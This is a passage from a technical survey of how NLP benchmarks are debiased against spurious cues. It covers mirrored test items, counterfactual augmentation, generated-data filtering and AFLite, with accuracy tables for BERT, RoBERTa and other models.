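The mirrored test left cues that combine the claim with a warrant. Niven and Kao report that BERT beat chance when they trained it on negated claims as well, and they attribute this to such combinations. In an erratum, they explain that their published experiments had used the original claims for training, which kept these combinations from carrying over to the test. In the Google pair, the correct warrant contains "not" only when the claim does, so a model could get both items right with a rule that matches the warrant to the claim on that word. Wherever only one warrant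 contains "not", negating the claim reverses both the rule's choice and the correct answer, so the rule is exactly as accurate on the new items as on the old ones. This is an example of Schwartz and Stanovsky's general point that balancing single words can leave combinations of words predictive.

### New premises in Balanced COPA

Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, mirrored the training items instead and tested models on the original test set. They used COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a benchmark of 500 training items and 500 test items in which a model reads a premise and picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. COPA was hard for the systems of the time, but *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) describes it as no longer difficult.

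The cues in COPA are slight. The word "a" appears in only one of the alternatives in 21.2% of the training items, and that alternative is correct 57.5% of the time. The figures for "was" are 11.0% and 61.8%. Together, such cues still helped RoBERTa, which scored 59.6% when trained and tested on the alternatives without the premise.

To cancel these shortcuts, five fluent English speakers took every training item and wrote a new premise that made the wrong alternative correct. For example, the original premise "The stain came out of the shirt" has the alternatives "I bleached the shirt" (correct) and "I patched the shirt". The new premise, "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", makes the second alternative correct. Some paired premises differ by only one word, such as "I received a package" and "I received someone's package". The new items were slightly harder for people. By majority vote,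 crowdworkers answered 97% of a sample from the balanced set correctly, compared with 100% for the original, and they agreed with one another less often.

For testing, Kavumba and colleagues called an item easy if the model without premises answered it correctly in all three of its training runs. This gave 190 easy items and 310 hard ones. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over three runs. The "half" rows use a balanced set of the same size as the original.

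| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | original, 500 items | 83.9 | 71.9 | 76.5 |
| BERT | balanced half, 500 items | 76.8 | 72.8 | 74.3 |
| BERT | balanced, 1,000 items | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa | original, 500 items | 91.6 | 85.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa | balanced half, 500 items | 87.4 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| RoBERTa | balanced, 1,000 items | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

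Balanced training cut BERT's gap between easy and hard items from 12 points to 0.3, mostly because its score on the easy items fell by nine points. Its score on the hard items rose by 2.5 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs, and by only 0.9 with equal amounts of data. So BERT had relied on the cues but could do nearly as well without them. RoBERTa's gap of about six points after ordinary training suggests that it also relied on them to some extent, although Kavumba and colleagues conclude that it did not appear to.

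Kavumba and colleagues suggest that BERT coped here but failed on the arguments because COPA is easier. Older systems that only counted which words tend to occur together had already reached 71.4% on it. They also point to evidence that BERT is insensitive to negation. If it hardly distinguished a claim from its negation, it would pick the same warrant for both and score 50%, whatever else it had learned about arguments. The experiments also differ in design. Niven and Kao trained on the original items and tested on mirrored ones, while Kavumba and colleagues did the reverse, so only their models could learn from items on which the cues failed.

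### Crossing claims and evidence

Each item in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, pairs a claim with evidence from Wikipedia that supports it, refutes it or does not settle it. Annotators often made false claims by negating true ones, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims are in claims labeled "refutes". Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that BERT could label 61.7% of items correctly from the claim alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the only labels are "supports" and "refutes", RoBERTa reaches 79.1% from the claim alone, according to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020).

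Schuster and colleagues mirrored both halves of the item. For each original pair they wrote a new claim and new evidence that stated a contrary fact, then crossed the old and new sentences to make four pairs:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | supports | refutes |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | refutes | supports |

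The symmetric test set expands 239 original pairs of claims and evidence to 956. Every claim and every piece of evidence appears once under each label, so no word or phrase in either one predicts the label on its own. BERT scored 86.2% on FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.3% on the new pairs.

A claim-only rule is guaranteed to score 50% only on complete sets of four, and these scores leave out the original pairs. If the rule labels the original pair correctly, it gets one of the other three right. This may be why a deliberately weak model scored 43.1% on the symmetric test in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020).

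Crossing does not remove cues in the relation between claim and evidence. In the Tim Roth set, a rule that answers "supports" when both sentences name the same nationality is right in all four cases. The task does require comparing the sentences, but matching one word is a very limited comparison. Word matching is harder in other sets, such as one that pairs the claim that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers with evidence that he played only for the Giants.

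A symmetric training set would have been too expensive, so Schuster and colleagues reweighted the existing one until each telltale phrase was spread almost evenly across the labels. The weighted share of "did not" under "refutes" fell from 83% to 35%. BERT's score on the new pairs rose to 61.6%, while its score on ordinary FEVER items fell to 84.6%. Reweighting recovered only about 3 of the 28 points that had separated the two tests. *Learning from others' mistakes* lists later training methods, the best of which reached 66.3%. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a later dataset, VitaminC, that also uses similarly worded evidence with opposite labels.

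### When the partner contains new text

The revised Story Cloze Test weakens cues without adding mirrored items. Each item contains four sentences of a story and two possible endings, one of which is right. In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) built a simple classifier that ignored the story and still chose the right ending 71.5% of the time. Negation was more common in the wrong endings. The word "pizza" was too, perhaps because it came quickly to mind when writers needed a wrong object.

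For the revision, workers took complete stories and changed the last sentence so that the story no longer made sense. The new ending could differ in length by at most three words, and workers could not simply insert "not". The ending-only classifier scored 64.4% on the revised test. A system that had led the field with 77.6% on the old test scored 60.8%, lower than the ending-only classifier.

Cues in the wording do not cancel exactly in this design, because each ending is always right or always wrong. Sharma and colleagues made the right and wrong endings more alike, roughly halving the variation in how often word sequences occurred in one kind rather than the other. But any sign that someone has edited a sentence still gives away the wrong ending. Pairing a right option with a wrong one, as the paired version of the question-answering benchmark TruthfulQA also does, does not by itself cancel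 any cue in their wording. To cancel the cues exactly, each pair of endings would need a second story in which the wrong ending became right.

The new text in a mirrored item can make a cue useful again, even when the rest of the item is identical to the original. Some new premises in Balanced COPA, like the one about the shirt, contain "did not" and "anymore". *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reprints another, about a woman who "did not tolerate her friend's difficult behavior anymore". If such phrases are more common in the new premises, a model can partly tell new items from old ones. It could then choose the alternative with the cue when the premise looks old and the other alternative when it looks new.

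Suppose the cue is right on a share q of the original items it applies to, and therefore on 1 − q of their partners. Suppose also that the model recognises an item as old or new with probability t, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the cue. Its accuracy on these items is then

tq + (1 − t)(1 − q).

If the model distinguishes new items from originals no better than chance, t is 0.5 and so is its accuracy. If it always distinguishes them correctly, its accuracy is q, the same as without the added partners. For "was" in COPA, where q = 0.618, a model that correctly identified 80% of the items as original or new would score about 57%.

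Kavumba and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their writers to keep each new premise as close as possible to the original in length, style and wording. BERT does not seem to have learned the trick much, because it lost its advantage on the easy test items. All the premises in the test set were original, so a model using the trick would have followed the original cues and kept that advantage. VQA v2 carries less of this risk because its partner images are photographs from the same collection as the originals.

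## Training on counterfactual and generated examples

Mirrored pairs can also serve as training data. If a training set contains both a hostile review of a horror film and a friendly version of the same review, the word "horror" does not help a model tell them apart. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers make such counterfactual edits. Counterfactually augmented data is a training set that combines original items with their edited versions.

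### Editing reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues asked workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews, keep the text coherent and change nothing else. The workers swapped adjectives, put scare quotes around praise, added qualifiers such as "only slightly" and turned three stars into eight. The training set had 1,707 original reviews and one edited version of each. The table shows percentage accuracy for BERT and for a linear classifier based on word counts.

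| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original and edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The last two rows use equal amounts of training data. Replacing half of the original reviews with edited ones raised the linear classifier's accuracy on edited reviews by 33 points and lowered its accuracy on the originals by 1.4 points. Part of the gain came from a change in how well words such as "horror" and "romantic" predicted sentiment. The classifier gave these words high weights when trained on original reviews alone, but workers had no reason to change them when editing, so they no longer predicted sentiment in the combined data.

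Models trained on edited reviews have an advantage on the edited test reviews, because the same pool of workers wrote both. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Reviews and posts from other sources give better evidence. Trained on the combined data, BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3% when trained on the same number of original reviews. Across five kinds of model and these three sources, training on the combined data gave higher scores in 14 of 15 comparisons.

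For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues took about 1,700 training pairs from SNLI. Workers wrote two new premises for each pair, one for each of the other labels, and kept the hypothesis unchanged. They also wrote two new hypotheses for the original premise. Each pair thus became five items, about 8,300 in all. The table compares BERT's accuracy after training on these items and after training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs.

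| Training pairs | Ordinary SNLI test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 augmented | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

The augmented data helped most on items with edited premises. Three of the five items in each set share a hypothesis but have three different labels, so a rule based only on the hypothesis gets exactly one right. The other two items have newly written hypotheses, and the workers' habits can create new cues in them. When workers edited a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often.

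A hypothesis-only network scored 60.2% on the ordinary test after training on ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the augmented data. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.7%. Kaushik and colleagues attribute most of the remaining advantage to the original items, because the network fell to 32.4% when they left those items out. The edited hypotheses are a more likely source, because each original hypothesis occurs once under every label in the full set and so doesn't help predict the label. Leaving out the original items leaves each original hypothesis with only the other labels. This creates a skew in the opposite direction, which can hide the cues in the edited hypotheses.

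### When edits balance a word

Gardner and colleagues worked out when local edits remove single-word artifacts. They start from their model of biased writing, in which a writer discards a word's "wrong" label with probability r. They then consider the edited items that contain the word. Among these, s is the share whose label the editor changed, and e is the share in which the editor inserted the word. If these quantities are independent of one another and of the other words, then with two labels

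p(positive | word, after editing) = [1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r).

The formula is easier to read as a statement about the skew, meaning the distance between this share and 0.5:

skew after editing = (1 − e)(1 − 2s) × skew before editing.

The skew disappears if there was none to begin with, if e = 1, or if s = 1/2. Setting e = 1 would mean that editors inserted every word in the edited texts, which is hardly possible with language. In practice, removing the skew therefore requires editors to change the label half the time, whichever words they edit.

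Suppose r = 0.5 and 300 items contain "amazing", so 200 are positive and 100 are negative. Editors change other parts of each text but leave "amazing" in place, so e = 0.

- If they change half the labels in each group, 100 of the positive items become negative and 50 of the negative items become positive. The edited set has 150 of each, and the skew is gone.
- If they change every label, the edited set has 100 positive items and 200 negative ones. "Amazing" now predicts a negative label as strongly as it used to predict a positive one.

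The condition applies to the edited items alone. Kaushik and colleagues kept the originals, so changing every label is right because the combined set then has 300 positive and 300 negative items. Changing half the labels would give 350 positive and 250 negative.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is very strong. Editors making a review positive add positive words, and "amazing" was among the ten words that workers in the IMDb study inserted most often for this purpose. Counterfactual editing can therefore balance "horror", which editors leave alone, without balancing "amazing".

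Gardner and colleagues compared the theory with hand-edited test items for two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, many words in the original questions were skewed towards one answer, but almost every word in the edited questions fell within the range expected by chance. The median s was 0.43, and at that value the formula predicts that a word left in place keeps at most about a seventh of its skew. For IMDb, where every edit changed the label, the edited reviews showed no visible improvement over the originals.

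### Generalisation to other NLI data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested models trained on the edited NLI pairs on a different source of text. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 augmented pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They ran 20 versions with different settings for each training set and compared median accuracy on MultiNLI.

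Models trained on the augmented pairs did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gain came from more varied wording. The originals contained 21,500 different four-word sequences, the augmented set 42,500, and the ordinary set of the same size 60,200. An edited item adds less new language than a new one because it repeats most of an existing item.

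Training on the augmented data also made one shortcut worse, leaving RoBERTa less robust to negation. Huang and colleagues used a test that adds "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the originals plus more than 6,000 edited items than after training on the originals alone or on ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues conclude that if editing an item takes a crowdworker as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to collect edits as training data.

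### What a narrow range of edits leaves out

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation based on the words that editors leave unchanged. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor turns the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". Every other word, including "two", appears under both labels. A simple model trained on this pair would rely entirely on the verb and miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something".

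Counterfactual edits make a model ignore whatever the editors left alone, whether or not it matters to the task. Joshi and He show this in a linear model with robust features, whose relation to the label stays the same in new data, and spurious features, whose relation changes. If editors change all the robust features, the model learns to use only those. If they change only a few, the model ignores the other robust features along with the spurious ones. It can then be worse than a model trained without edits if the edited features carry too little information about the label.

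To see whether this happens with real edits, Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI pairs by kind of change. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single kind, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows percentage accuracy on three kinds of edited test items, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
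|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by about four points but reduced it by seven on word replacements and by 14 on changes of negation. Phrase replacements transferred better, probably because the category is broad enough to include many word replacements. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on every kind of edit tested. Accuracy on changes to quantity words, for example, rose from 61.0% to 70.8%.

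Joshi and He also found why negation had become a stronger shortcut. Contradictions were already the largest group among SNLI items with a negation in the hypothesis, and they made up an even larger share in the augmented data. On MultiNLI items that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on augmented data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. Word overlap also became more predictive of the label, because entailments made up a larger share of high-overlap items in the augmented data. Models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the HANS items whose labels conflict with the word-overlap cue.

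### Why the results differ

The negative findings do not contradict Kaushik and colleagues' NLI results, because they tested NLI only on SNLI items and edits of them. Their tests on other sources were for sentiment, where many cues are words such as "horror" that editors can safely leave unchanged. In NLI, most words can affect the label in some sentence pair, so leaving a word unchanged is more likely to hide something the model needs.

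The benefit of augmented data also depends on the amount of data and the choice of model. Joshi and He found that augmented data gave better accuracy on MultiNLI than ordinary data only up to about 2,000 items. Ordinary data keeps adding new constructions, whereas further edits mostly repeat familiar kinds of change. BERT scored about the same with augmented data (60.2%) as with ordinary data (59.7%), but RoBERTa, which was trained on much more raw text, scored 70.0% with augmented data and 73.8% with ordinary data. A stronger model may already be able to learn from ordinary items what the edits were supposed to teach.

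More varied edits help. When Joshi and He increased the number of edit types but kept the training set at 1,400 items, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model write counterfactuals that resemble the original document but change more of it than minimal edits do. Adding these to the training data improved sentiment classification on both the original source and others, and in some settings they worked better than edits written by people.

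### Cues in model-written NLI data

Language models can produce new items cheaply, but their text has recurring patterns too. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, three language models recreated part of SNLI by writing hypotheses for its premises. BERT labelled 86% to 96% of the items correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with 67% to 69% for the weaker classifiers of 2018 on SNLI itself. The language models used many of the same strategies as crowdworkers. A dataset from one language model also has in effect a single writer, so there are no other writers to offset its patterns.

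The researchers do not determine how much these cues would harm a model trained on both sentences. Even so, the scores are a reason to filter generated items before using them.

### Generating and filtering

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, generated new examples and filtered them using the z-statistic. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on SNLI to write a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis. Many of the hypotheses did not fit their labels, so they also trained GPT-2 to give each hypothesis a low probability under the wrong labels. They then discarded any item whose label seemed unlikely to a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI. This removed much ungrammatical and mislabelled text, but it could also remove valid items that go against SNLI's cues, since RoBERTa had learned from the same skewed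 data.

The filter, which Wu and colleagues call z-filtering, builds a new dataset in batches:

1. For every feature and label, calculate how far the items accepted so far depart from balance, using the z-statistic.
2. For each label, list the features with the highest z.
3. From the next batch, accept only items that contain none of the features listed for their own label.
4. Recalculate and repeat until no items are left.

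If "nobody" is on the list for contradiction, for example, the filter rejects further contradictions with "nobody" but can still accept entailments that contain it. As these accumulate, the skew shrinks and the word may drop off the list. The features include single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT model. The BERT predictions let the filter catch word combinations that no single count would reveal. But Ravuru and Srivastava point out that someone still has to choose the features in advance.

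The filter rejected about 85% of what GPT-2 had written, which shows how thoroughly the generator had learned SNLI's cues. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the generator further on the SNLI items that the filter accepts, and lowered the probability of the words that had caused rejections. They combined the new output with SNLI in several ways. For two of these, the table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on the SNLI test set and on SNLI-hard, the part of the test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

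| Training data | Items | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,367 | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| SNLI kept whole, filtered items added | 1,142,475 | 90.7 | 81.8 |
| SNLI filtered, filtered items added | 927,906 | 88.1 | 82.8 |

Filtering the original items as well gave the larger gain on SNLI-hard but lowered the score on the ordinary test by more than two points. Both new datasets are much larger than SNLI, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. Wu and colleagues report larger gains on other tests, up to 13.3 points on HANS and up to 4.2 points on average across a set of adversarial NLI tests. Debiased focal loss, applied to the original data, did slightly better on SNLI-hard, at 83.0%, and still scored 89.6% on the ordinary test. This method leaves the items unchanged but gives less weight in training to those that a hypothesis-only model can easily classify.

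### New premises for telltale hypotheses

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) used a language model for the premise editing that Kaushik and colleagues had paid workers to do. He looked for word pairs that strongly predict a label in SNLI, such as "nobody is", and sampled hypotheses that contain them. GPT-5-mini then edited each premise so that the unchanged hypothesis needed a different label. He kept an edit only if two language-model judges both approved it.

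He first trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained network, on all of SNLI and then trained it further on 14,631 pairs of original and edited items. When the further training used only these pairs, accuracy on ordinary SNLI items fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. To prevent this, he added an equal number of ordinary SNLI items, drawing a new random sample for each of three passes through the data, and accuracy fell only to 88.4%. The share of test pairs in which the network labelled both items correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0% with or without the added items.

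The editing balances only two of the three labels. GPT-5-mini turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral items into one or the other, so no edited item is neutral. In the test pairs, "nobody is" appears equally often with contradiction and entailment. The phrase no longer distinguishes between these two labels, but it does rule out neutral. Single-word balance would require it to appear equally often with all three labels.

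The 468 test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, and Román Jaimes did not test the network on HANS or MultiNLI. A test on HANS would be useful because his instructions for creating entailments required premises that explicitly confirm the details of the hypothesis. In one example, GPT-5-mini added "tall" to a premise so that it would entail "A tall human standing". Such edits increase the word overlap in entailed pairs, so they may strengthen the shortcut that HANS was built to detect.

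## Filtering out the items a model finds easy

Adversarial filtering uses a trained model instead of the list of features used in Wu and colleagues' z-filtering. The dataset's makers train a classifier on part of the data, test it on the rest, and remove or replace the items it answers easily. They do not need to know which cues the classifier relied on.

### Replacing wrong endings

*SWAG* (2018) introduced the method and a dataset of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. Each question gives the beginning of a description and four possible endings. One example, which *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) reprints, begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong ones is "is in the crowd, watching the dancers".

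The right endings come from existing text, while language models write the wrong ones. A classifier may therefore recognise a wrong ending by its style, without using the context. To prevent this, the makers generate many more wrong endings than they need and then work in rounds:

1. Train a classifier on some of the questions to tell right endings from wrong ones.
2. Apply it to the other questions and find the wrong endings that it easily recognises.
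3. Replace these with generated endings that it finds harder to recognise.
4. Divide the questions again and repeat until the classifier can no longer pick out the wrong endings.

SWAG used several models together as the classifier. The first models tested on the finished dataset scored 59%, and BERT soon reached 86%. *HellaSwag* (2019) therefore repeated the procedure with stronger models to write and judge the endings. It took its contexts from video descriptions and the how-to site WikiHow. The first models tested on it scored 47%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

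This form of filtering requires a way to generate replacements, and the dataset's makers must retrain the classifier in every round. It also leaves correct endings written by humans next to wrong ones written by machines, so a model that is better than the original classifier at telling the two apart can still use the difference.

### How AFLite scores items

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced AFLite, a cheaper method that only deletes items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave it a theoretical basis and tested it on other datasets, and researchers have since applied it to TruthfulQA as well. It works as follows:

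1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every other item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
2. Split the items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the embedding, and record its predictions for the held-out items. Do this for many random splits (64 in both papers' language experiments).
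3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the k items with the highest scores, but only items that score at least τ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than k items reach τ in a round, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

Sakaguchi and colleagues removed up to 500 items per round, while Le Bras and colleagues removed up to 10,000 for SNLI. Both set τ to 0.75.

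Le Bras and colleagues derive the score from a quantity that they call representation bias. For a set of items S and a random held-out part T, it is

R(S) = average over T of [accuracy on T of a classifier trained on the rest of S].

Ideally, one would search all sufficiently large subsets of the data for the one with the lowest R, but there are far too many. If every held-out part has the same size and is equally likely, R(S) equals the average predictability score of the items in S, so deleting high-scoring items is a practical way to lower R.

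### One round on eight items

Suppose a dataset has eight NLI items and two labels, and each item's embedding is a single number, 1 if the hypothesis contains a negation and 0 if not. The last column of the table shows the first-round scores.

| Item | Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A man plays guitar on a stage | Nobody is playing music | contradiction | 1 |
| 2 | Children run across a field | The children are not moving | contradiction | 1 |
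| 3 | A woman reads a book on a train | Nobody is reading | contradiction | 1 |
| 4 | The street is empty | Nobody is on the street | entailment | 0 |
| 5 | A dog catches a ball | An animal catches something | entailment | 1 |
| 6 | Two boys swim in a lake | People are swimming | entailment | 1 |
| 7 | A chef slices an onion | Someone is cutting a vegetable | entailment | 1 |
| 8 | A girl sleeps on a sofa | The girl is running outside | contradiction | 0 |

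For simplicity, suppose each split holds out one item with a negation and one without. The classifier can learn only which label is more common in each group. When item 1 is held out, the training items with a negation are two contradictions and one entailment, so the classifier correctly predicts "contradiction". The same happens with items 2 and 3. When item 4 is held out, all three training items with a negation are contradictions, so the classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction". Items 5 to 8 follow the same pattern with the labels reversed.

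With τ = 0.75 and k = 4, six items qualify for removal and the algorithm removes four of them. If it removes items 1, 2, 5 and 6, one contradiction and one entailment remain among the items with a negation, and the same is true of the items without one, so negation no longer predicts the label. In the next round, the only training item in the same group as a held-out item always has the opposite label, so every score is 0 and the algorithm stops.

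Deleting all six items at once would have left only items 4 and 8, and negation would have become a perfect cue for entailment. AFLite therefore removes a limited number of items and then recalculates the scores. Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a simpler filter that used one model and one pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the SNLI items left by the simpler filter and 62.6% on a set of the same size left by AFLite.

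They also tested AFLite on artificial data with a known cue. The task was to assign points to one of two concentric rings, which no straight line can separate. For 75% of the points, they added features that revealed the answer. In the version with the widest gap between the rings, filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%. A non-linear classifier, which could learn the rings themselves, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

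In this experiment, a linear classifier could use the cue but could not do the task. The two are rarely so easy to separate in language data. The embeddings come from a model fine-tuned on the complete items, so they may reflect the items' meaning as well as the cues. A high predictability score means the label is easy to read from the embedding, whatever the reason.

### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues developed AFLite for a large successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge. The original challenge has 273 problems written by experts. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the task is to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer. Most of the problems come in pairs like this, called twins, which have the same two options but opposite answers.

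For WinoGrande, crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions in the same format, and other workers judged 53,000 of them valid. Sakaguchi and colleagues set aside 6,000 of the valid questions to fine-tune RoBERTa for the embeddings and ran AFLite on the other 47,000. After filtering, 12,282 remained, about a quarter.

Some of the deleted questions had a cue that counting single words would not reveal. In one, William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak. The negative word "weak" matches the less flattering description. Whether matching them is a shortcut is debatable, since it is common sense that weak people climb easier walls.

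On the filtered test set, RoBERTa scored 79.1%, BERT 64.9% and people 94.0%. When RoBERTa received only the words around the blank that replaces the pronoun, it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing.

RoBERTa's 79.1% depended on items that AFLite had rejected. Sakaguchi and colleagues had put about 31,000 of them back into the training set, and when they trained BERT and RoBERTa on the 9,248 filtered items alone, both stayed at chance. The small number of items does not explain this, since RoBERTa reached 74.7% with 10,234 items from the larger training set. The experiment does not show whether the rejected items taught the skill in an easier form or taught cues that still worked on the filtered test.

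### SNLI before and after filtering

Le Bras and colleagues used RoBERTa embeddings to reduce SNLI's 550,000 training items to 92,000, and filtered the evaluation items as well. The table shows percentage accuracy on SNLI's development set, with a random selection of 92,000 training items for comparison.

| | All of SNLI | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
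| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set accounts for only about four points of the drop in the models' scores. The hypothesis-only score fell by more than 23 points but was still well above 33%. Cues in the wording may not explain all of that margin, because the filtered set has many more neutral items than contradictions, and a model can score higher by favouring the more common label.

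RoBERTa also scored over 90% on the original versions of MultiNLI and QNLI, a question-answering dataset recast as sentence pairs. After filtering, it scored 66.2% on MultiNLI and 77.7% on QNLI.

Le Bras and colleagues tested whether filtered training data produce better models. They used a milder filter that kept 182,000 items, and evaluated the models on out-of-distribution data, which are collected differently from the training data. The clearest gains were on the cue-conflicting items of HANS, all of which are non-entailments. The table shows RoBERTa's percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

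| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

These are large improvements, although the constituent score had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. The reported scores also leave out the HANS items whose correct answer is entailment. If the milder filter also favours neutral items, a model trained on the filtered data may simply answer "entailment" less often, which would raise every number in the last row.

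Results on other tests were mixed. In seven categories from two collections of diagnostic items, training on the filtered data, only a third of SNLI, changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.1 points compared with training on all of SNLI. On Adversarial NLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to mislead a model, training on the filtered data and then on each round's own items gave gains of 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points in the three rounds.

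Dataset cartography is another way to select items by how a model responds to them. It tracks the model's confidence in the correct label during training, and items are classed as ambiguous if that confidence fluctuates. Gardner and colleagues applied their z-test to SNLI's ambiguous items, after balancing the labels, and to a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words were significantly skewed in the ambiguous items than in the random sample, and the improvement covered both common words with a slight skew and extreme cases.

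Gardner and colleagues warn that deleting items can nearly eliminate a word from the data. In SNLI's training set, only 13 items with "nobody" are not contradictions. Balancing the word by deletion alone would leave about 20 items, made up of those 13 and six or seven contradictions. A model would then have very few examples from which to learn how "nobody" affects an inference.

### Hard, ambiguous and mislabelled items

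In the eight-item example, item 4 survived because its label went against the cue. It would also have survived if an annotator had chosen that label by mistake, because the filter checks only whether the classifier's prediction matches the label.

Some of the SNLI items that Le Bras and colleagues print as examples of what AFLite retains have questionable labels. In one, the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" is labelled neutral. In another, the premise describes a player kicking the ball towards the goal, and the hypothesis that a player is passing the ball in a football match is labelled a contradiction. Le Bras and colleagues regard the retained items as more nuanced, but they acknowledge that filtering may also delete items that are genuinely easy. Either effect could help explain why human accuracy fell by ten points.

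Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect using the judgments of the five people who had labelled each validation item in SNLI and MultiNLI. They adapted AFLite to filter only the evaluation items and ran it with embeddings from 18 pretrained models. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the items. People had agreed strongly on the labels of the removed items but agreed less on those that remained, and this agreement was lower when the filter used a stronger model.

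Low agreement can mean that an item is difficult, that it has more than one defensible answer, or that its label is wrong, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which was most common. They suggest collecting more judgments for such items and testing whether models can predict how people's answers are distributed. Accuracy treats the majority's label as the only right answer, so it is poorly suited to a test of mostly disputed items.

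### Bias against the model used as the filter

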